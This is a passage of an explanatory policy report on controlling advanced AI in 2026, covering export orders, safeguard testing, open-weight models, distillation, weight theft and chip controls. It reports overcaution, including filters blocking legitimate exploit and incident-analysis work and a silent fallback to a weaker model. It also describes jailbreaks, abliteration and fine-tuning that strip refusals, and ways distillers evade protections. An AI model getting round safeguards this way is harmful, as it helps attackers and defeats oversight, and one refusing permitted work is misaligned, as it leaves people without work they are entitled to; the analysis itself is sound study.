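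The letter used export controls, which until then had mainly restricted chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic would need the government's approval before any foreign national could use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system.

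Anthropic could not comply with the letter because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card may suggest where someone is, but not their citizenship. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans and the vetted defenders who had just received Mythos 5. The company's older models stayed available.

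Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which says the letter gave no details. The company traced the order to the Amazon jailbreak and tried the same tasks on other models. Other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, as Mowshowitz had argued. In Amazon's report, Fable had also written code to demonstrate one exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If those tests are right, a foreign attacker lost very little when Fable went offline.

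Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. A fully enforced order would have shut out a British hospital while still letting American criminals use the models. The order would have made more sense as a way to keep the technology from foreign governments, but a foreign intelligence service can probably open an account under an American name.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited a new assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach the wrong people. DW reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter, seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the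 government.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised to give officials earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Perhaps the most important change was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

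The company had argued that no provider could meet the standard the order implied, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. It wanted any power to block a model to rest on a law with a fair and transparent process. The settlement created no such law, so a future administration could issue a similar order, and companies would still not know how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials act.

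### How well the safeguards hold

Before Fable's release, the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours did not produce one either. But Amazon's much narrower jailbreak became known within three days.

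The tests are therefore good evidence that a broad jailbreak takes a lot of skilled work, at least for now. They do not measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed, and Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Trained refusals alone can be far weaker. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The developers had trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure does not show how well it would perform against an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

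A success rate also says nothing about how much an attacker gains. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of a jailbreak. Evaluators would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily somebody could discover it.

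They would add up the scores to set a minimum level, which they could raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same output today would score 0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

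The proposed scale would have put the Amazon jailbreak near the bottom, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic benefits from a scale with that result, so it matters who does the scoring. The scale also implies that safeguards on a hosted model become less useful over time, because once a downloadable model has the same skill, blocking that skill on Fable mainly inconveniences honest users.

The safeguards already affect those users. Requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model trigger Fable's fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Most of the people affected are probably innocent. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is malicious and that the safeguards catch every one. At a 5% fallback rate, a million sessions would produce 50,000 fallbacks, of which 49,000, or 98%,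 would involve honest users. The real share of malicious sessions is unknown, but at that fallback rate it would have to exceed 2.5% before most fallbacks involved malicious users.

Blocks mainly affect people who work on dangerous subjects, such as security researchers, who might see several in a morning. After the change in June, Fable also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company describes less damage than Mowshowitz had predicted.

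Secret restrictions are worse for researchers than visible ones. At first, Fable passed requests that looked like distillation attempts to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the user, although users were told about other fallbacks. A researcher could therefore have published results about Fable that came from Opus 4.8. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the fallback visible on 11 June.

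### Concentrated power and the defenders' head start

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects more broadly that gated access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies and draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It also expects the protection to be brief, citing Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. On that estimate, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

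The concern about power is well founded. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it, and would have to ask the AI company to reconsider. The US government helps choose who gets access to the Specialized tier. After the June order, a foreign power company would have reason to wonder how long it could rely on such a tool.

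Stimson expects some countries to turn to Chinese models instead. Their access to those models may be less dependable than they hope, because China's commerce ministry has reportedly discussed restricting exports of the country's best models, according to Business Standard.

The evidence that access controls take resources from repairs is weaker. Stimson notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, but does not show that controls on AI models had anything to do with it. Glasswing's original budget supports the criticism better. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its model as it donated to open-source security groups, but there turned out to be too few people to make repairs. The company has since said it will shift its support towards fixing flaws, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for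 open-source security.

Anthropic replies mainly that defenders need a head start. In May it said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely, and that several developers would soon have such a model. Withholding Mythos entirely would have left the flaws in place for the next developer's customers to find. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, attackers could have exploited a single flaw while maintainers were still taking two weeks to repair each serious one. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

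The disagreement is mostly about how long the restrictions should last and who should run them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. Such a body would have no model to sell, and it could publish its criteria and hear appeals.

The head start is already getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the details, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, but it gives volunteers who were already behind a third of the time to fix it.

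## Controlling copies of a model's weights

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the provider can filter a request, close an account or switch the model off. A developer can lose this control if it publishes the weights, if somebody steals them, or if another developer distils the model's abilities into weights of its own.

### What changes when the weights leave

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from the Hugging Face website and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai saw none of the requests, so it could not have filtered them or closed an account. A criminal who downloads the model gets the same privacy. If Z.ai regretted the release, it could take down its own copy but could not remove the copies other people had already downloaded.

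Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. One way is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the model complying. Another is *abliteration*, in which the user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it.

Closed models rely much less on trained refusals. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of safe and risky hacking tasks, three open-weight models completed about 59% to 64% of the risky tasks at one of the benchmark's settings. Five of the seven closed models completed none, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41% and Opus 4.8 completed 22%. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. Some of these models might have refused on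 their own if the filter had not acted first, but a thief who copied only the weights would not copy the safeguards that produced almost all the refusals in this test.

The filters also blocked legitimate work. The same five closed models refused every request to demonstrate a flaw, including those labeled safe in the benchmark.

Trained refusals can depend heavily on how a user words the request, so an attacker can avoid some of them by leaving out the motive. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but lacked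 the malicious framing.

GLM-5.2 was less dangerous than its willingness suggested. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved no challenge in a suite of long simulated attacks, although it often completed the scouting or an early break-in. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

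Developers of open-weight models also differ in how much effort they put into refusals. *BioTIER* (2026) measures how often models decline dangerous biology requests. OpenAI's larger open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, declined 47% of the time, GLM-5.2 33% and DeepSeek-V3.1 under 6%. None came close to the best closed models, though several older closed models also scored badly. These scores are for the models as released, before anyone tries to remove the refusals.

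Further training can make a model more skilled as well as less restrained. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on security work, which raised its success rate on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, from 29.6% to 58.1%. It then scored higher than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, which are both larger models. A test on release day can therefore understate what an open-weight model will be able to do a few months later, even if its developer makes no further changes.

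### The dispute over open release

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), which The Wire China calls a first for a Chinese model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If so, the copying probably came late in K3's development, because the export-control shutdown had limited public access to Fable to less than three weeks in total.

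K3 is too big for most people to run at home. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. But an attacker can rent such chips by the hour, or use a hosting company that has already loaded the model.

Some US officials responded to the rise of Chinese open-weight models by considering whether to ban American companies from using them. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, so it has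 a commercial interest in their success.

The signatories first argue on economic grounds that a start-up or university can adapt an open-weight model without paying frontier-model prices or depending on a single supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

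The best evidence for the point about defenders comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July, its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Trusted access might also have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had been vetted before the attack began.

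The letter is weaker on what to do about a model that turns out to be dangerous. Its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but copies of an open-weight model would already be in circulation by the time any harm was demonstrated.

Amodei replied within days, in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He doubts the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, especially in biology, and thinks tests should settle the question. The testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.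 Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

Both sides reject a ban on business use, and they are right to reject it as a way to prevent misuse. A company that obeys the ban is very unlikely to be planning an attack. The criminals who run ARTEX on DeepSeek's models would carry on, and so would anyone outside the United States. The ban would also remove a defensive tool, since a firm in Hugging Face's position could no longer turn to GLM-5.2. There are other arguments for a ban, such as the risk of insecure code. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when politically sensitive topics such as Tibet were mentioned. That is a reason for a bank to avoid the model, but a bank avoiding it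 does not affect what a criminal can do with it.

Testing open and closed models equally would still be harder on the open ones. Filters can help a hosted model pass but not an open-weight one, so a sensible tester would remove the open model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous skill and judge the result. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, makes a related objection to Amodei's September plan to certify models that cross certain capability thresholds. A closed developer can certify its model because it controls every copy, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from a published one. Xataka adds that copies of Qwen and DeepSeek are already on millions of servers and hard drives, so the burden would fall mainly on American and European developers who might have competed with them. This is true of existing models, but it does not follow that the next, more dangerous model should be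 exempt from the test.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks, including cyber threats. His example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. An open-weight model cannot have such a switch, so the bill in effect exempts the models that are hardest to stop.

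His argument holds for rules that act on the model, but a government could also reduce the harm without restricting open release, for example by controlling the materials for a biological weapon or by paying for software repairs. Whether such measures would be enough depends on the capability. If a model let a novice start a pandemic, relying on other defences alone would be reckless. The signatories' position is much easier to defend for models that make existing kinds of fraud somewhat cheaper.

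The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes giving American developers the antitrust safe harbour they want, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank wants to win back users from Chinese open-weight models, which had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

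A schedule would help defenders prepare, because they would know roughly when a capability was due to become public. But the models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and the think tank admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions is narrow. For hacking skill, that range may not exist. If the best Chinese model is already dangerous, a better American one would probably fail an honest evaluation, and the developer would then have to miss its date or weaken the test.

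### China's own debate

The day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China notes that he also warned about the advance of AI in the same speech, and suggests that open release has suited both Beijing and Chinese companies so far but that limits may now be necessary. China's commerce ministry has reportedly discussed export restrictions, which would be hard to combine with letting foreigners download the country's best models.

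According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners tested the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

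GLM-5.3 still lacked strong safeguards after the two weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

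Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model with this ability, less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Project Glasswing therefore had a short head start over people using a downloadable model to build exploits, even if GLM-5.3 is not as good as Mythos.

### When a rival releases first

In the timing model's base case, one developer's open release sets W at month 18, and defences are ready in month 30 (D), leaving an unprotected period of 12 months. If the developer delays the release until month 30 and nobody else provides the capability sooner, that period falls to zero.

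Now suppose that a rival publishes an equally capable model in month 21:

W = min(30, 21) = 21

Unprotected period = 30 − 21 = 9 months

The first developer's year of waiting has gained society three months. A rule that binds every developer in one country has the same weakness if the rival is in another country.

Nobody knows the date of a rival's release in advance, so it helps to treat it as a matter of chance. Suppose that each rival has a 10% chance of publishing an equivalent model in any month after month 18, independently of the others. With n rivals, the chance that a given month passes without a release is 0.9^n. The average delay in W is the sum of the chances that no rival has published after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 months:

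Average delay = (1 − 0.9^(12n)) / (1 − 0.9^n)

| Rivals able to publish | Chance that defences are ready in time | Average delay in W | Average unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 months | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 7.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 3% | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Each extra developer makes restraint by the others less useful, and so gives them less reason to hold back. If the three rivals also agreed to wait, the developer's delay would again close the whole gap. Real rivals are not independent. They share methods and copy one another, and Chinese export restrictions could remove several of them at once.

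By the same measure, Z.ai's two-week delay would shorten a 12-month unprotected period to about 11 and a half months. The delay could help more if the partners used it to fix the most serious flaws they found.

### Making open weights safer

A developer can try to publish a model that lacks a dangerous skill, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little. The simplest method is to filter the training data. Before pre-training, the developer uses keyword searches and a classifier to remove documents on, say, how to make a virus more transmissible, so the model never learns what they contain.

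In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data makes it hard to teach the model that material later. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or connected them to a search tool. They were also very small by current standards, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

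Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is specialised. A developer can remove papers on enhancing pathogens and keep the rest of biology, although the model will then be less useful to some vaccine researchers. Hacking, however, draws on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read code closely enough to repair a flaw can often find one to exploit, so a filter broad enough to stop it finding exploitable flaws would also ruin its ability to repair them.

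Hacking skill is also easier to restore to a model than biological skill. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. A group with modest resources can therefore make improvements like the one in *CyberFactory*. Checking a biological design can take weeks in a laboratory and may require materials that governments control.

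A second approach is to make a model resist retraining. During training, the developer simulates an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. But a real attacker can choose different data or settings, or train for longer, so success against the attacks a developer has tried gives limited assurance about others. The developer also can't patch the model if someone finds a better attack.

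In his reply to the open letter, Amodei mentions "modular training strategies", which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have studied, as a promising method. Modular training aims to steer what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate part of the network. The developer could then keep the full model on its servers for vetted customers and delete the dangerous part from the version it publishes. This would save the cost of training two models, but it would not stop someone from training the deleted skill back in. The method also depends on a clean separation, which is again more plausible for virology than for hacking.

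None of these methods helps with weights that developers have already published. The methods also depend on each developer's cooperation, because one company's filtered model doesn't protect people from an unfiltered model with the same capabilities.

### Protecting weights from theft

A thief needs to copy the weights only once. To prevent theft, a developer can encrypt the stored weights, keep fewer copies, give only a few employees access, and require a second person's approval for anything unusual. It can also have staff work with the model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights. Anthropic's tightly restricted computing clusters, built during its autumn delay, serve this purpose.

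Limiting outgoing data slows theft because model weights are large files. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in a little over two hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the secure servers at 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The cap need not affect ordinary users much, because text answers are so small. A thief can respond by compressing the weights, sending them out through several channels or bribing somebody with physical access to a disk.

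Each measure slows research, because engineers need to work with a model's weights to train and improve it. A company that serves customers around the world also has to keep copies of the weights in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. A count of repairs, such as the 18,000 security problems Anthropic says it fixed, does not measure how likely a theft is, because an intruder may need only one unfixed problem.

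The consequences depend on who steals the model. A criminal group that posts the weights online makes the capability widely available at once. If that happened in month 14 of the base case, society would be unprotected for 16 months rather than 12. An intelligence service would more likely keep the model to itself. W would not change, but one very capable attacker would have the model early and without the provider's filters.

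### Limiting distillation

A provider can make distillation harder by making its model's answers less useful for training or by stopping others from collecting them. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning, run classifiers that flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back through the API. Hiding the reasoning means that a model trained on the answers has no worked solutions to imitate.

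Both companies claim large effects. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. The two figures measure different things, and both come from the companies.

Even a 99% cut could leave a distiller with plenty of data. Alibaba's campaign involved 151 million exchanges. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A 90% cut would leave about 15 million, close to the total that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers in February. The comparison is rough because raw exchanges are less valuable than carefully chosen examples, but it suggests that the amount left over matters more than the percentage cut.

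Distillers can also get around the measures, as Anthropic expects. ChinaTalk reports that a grey market of "transfer stations" resells access to Claude in China through foreign proxies, and that some stations sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Blocking one account does little if the data comes from thousands of real users. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a coding agent's actions remain visible.

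A provider can detect a distillation campaign while it is under way. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Anthropic traced one campaign to MiniMax through details of the requests and the servers behind them, then confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic did this before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that takes a week to recognise a new pattern could by then have lost much of what it wanted to protect.

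A detected distillation campaign may also matter less than it seems to. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the DeepSeek usage that Anthropic reported was probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model. The article describes the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax as much broader.

The law gives providers limited help against distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that trade secret protection requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret, while anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. A provider could argue that a distiller with many coordinated accounts learns more than a normal customer would, but each answer is still the kind a normal customer could get. The provider's case would be stronger if the distiller had obtained reasoning that the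 provider keeps hidden, so hiding reasoning may help providers legally as well as practically.

Tighter rules on customers would reduce distillation further. A provider could check every customer's identity or cap each account's usage. But honest customers would bear most of the inconvenience, and large software companies need high limits for ordinary work.

None of these measures applies to an open-weight teacher. The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorised distillation, which includes training on models with a permissive licence, can use a teacher's internal activations as well as its text. A follower that loses access to Claude can download GLM-5.3 and learn from it on its own servers, where nobody limits how many answers it collects.

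## Controlling chips and computing power

No provider can stop a follower from distilling an open-weight model on its own servers, but those servers need chips that only a few companies make. A government can count and track chips, which it cannot do with copies of a file.

Controls on computing power can limit either capability growth or access to models. A cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model slows the growth of frontier capabilities. Export controls, checks on cloud customers and limits on remote access restrict who can build or run a model, without capping the size of the largest training run.

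### Capping the size of a training run

Training a language model takes about six operations for every active parameter and every token of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, D is the number of tokens, and N is the number of *active* parameters, those the model uses for each token. In many recent models, these are a small share of all parameters. An auditor who distrusts a developer's figures can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 of them take about 96 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A developer that reported a much smaller run would have to explain what else it used the chips and electricity for.

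Existing compute thresholds rely on developers to self-report. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers above the threshold, but neither limits the size of a training run.

Historically, training compute has grown fourfold a year and better algorithms have added another 2.5-fold, for a total of tenfold. If governments froze the largest training runs at their present size, only better algorithms would advance the frontier, at roughly 40% of its former pace (log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.4). Developers below the cap could keep growing until they reached it. At fourfold growth, one with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute would get there in two years. The cap would therefore delay new capabilities, but it would also let more developers catch up with the leaders, and any of them could publish its model's weights.

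Regulators would also have to decide which compute to count. An older model may use a lot of compute to generate training data for a new one, and a finished model may use more by thinking longer about a hard question. Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers, avoid this accounting but require much harder tests.

### Who may buy chips

American export law measures each chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is about 16,000. Sellers apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for export licences. As The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, sellers already needed a licence before November 2026 to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its parent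 was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Chipmakers can design around such limits. Nvidia built the H20 to fall just below them, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. TPP is also a better measure of how well a chip trains models than of how well it runs them. A chip has to read the active weights from its memory to produce each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model.

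Generous licensing can undo a strict limit. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 to China case by case, up to half the number sold in the United States. Khawam estimates the resulting ceiling at nearly 900,000 chips, about twice the expected output of China's own factories for the year. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

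Signs of smuggling include chips missing from a data centre when an inspector visits, and a country importing more chips than its own industry could use. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, so eight networks could have supplied nearly 27,000. That is close to the number in the training example above, although the chips probably went to many buyers. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects.

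Enforcement has been slow. In late November, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues report that the department's agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

### Who may rent them

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

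A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November aims to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them to provide such access. Operators that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence.

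The data centre must find out who owns its customers, and the exporter must keep records of those checks. If the data centre will not provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers middlemen who train or provide models for a restricted company. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, but American companies there can instead report each month on the chips and their users.

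The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years for a 10^26 FLOP training run and about one year for a 10^25 FLOP run. The limit therefore rules out frontier training on a single rented cluster but leaves enough computing power for distillation and for running existing models.

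A customer might stay under the limit by renting slightly less than that amount from each of several providers. The rule adds together "linked" data centres that share computing work, which would cover an attempt to train one large model across them. But separate AI agents don't need linked data centres, so a company could probably run them at several sites without a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The same chips can run a language model, so somebody has to check that exempted chips aren't used for that.

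The immediate effect on Chinese developers may be modest. If halving a developer's compute sets it back a little over three months, losing 24% sets it back about 1.3 months. A developer that rented most of its chips would lose far more, and the rule also limits how much rented capacity can grow. Mint warns that the crackdown could start a rush to smuggle chips from Malaysia into China.

While closing this gap, BIS removed an export control on model weights. The control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

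### The bills in Congress

Three more measures were close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had yet passed the final package.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips. The January version gave Congress 30 days to block licences for less powerful chips, a procedure copied from arms sales. Khawam notes that Congress has introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that procedure and none has succeeded. The January version handled chips like the H20 better, because it would have denied licences for any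 new chip above the lower of its two performance limits.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or another way of monitoring stock. A chip can establish roughly where it is by answering signals from computers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai cannot answer a computer in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 25 milliseconds. If an answer takes longer than it should, the owner has to explain why. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require some cloud companies abroad to use tracking software. The check locates the chip but does not reveal whether a customer is logging in from another country.

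The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. As introduced, it would have given US allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions on sales to China and other countries of concern, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Negotiators have since softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need permission to do this work. This is the slowest of the three measures, because factories can keep making chips with the machines they already have.

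### Treating chips like uranium

All of these rules are aimed mainly at China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a different case for controlling chips. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what these groups can do, much as governments keep uranium away from them. This nonproliferation policy combines chip controls with protection of model weights and safeguards against misuse.

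One proposal would require a licence that names every buyer of chips, and a notice to the authorities whenever a chip is resold or moved. Inspectors would compare the number of chips in a data centre with the number declared, and cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the site between visits. Officials would verify the disposal of old chips so that nobody could secretly resell them.

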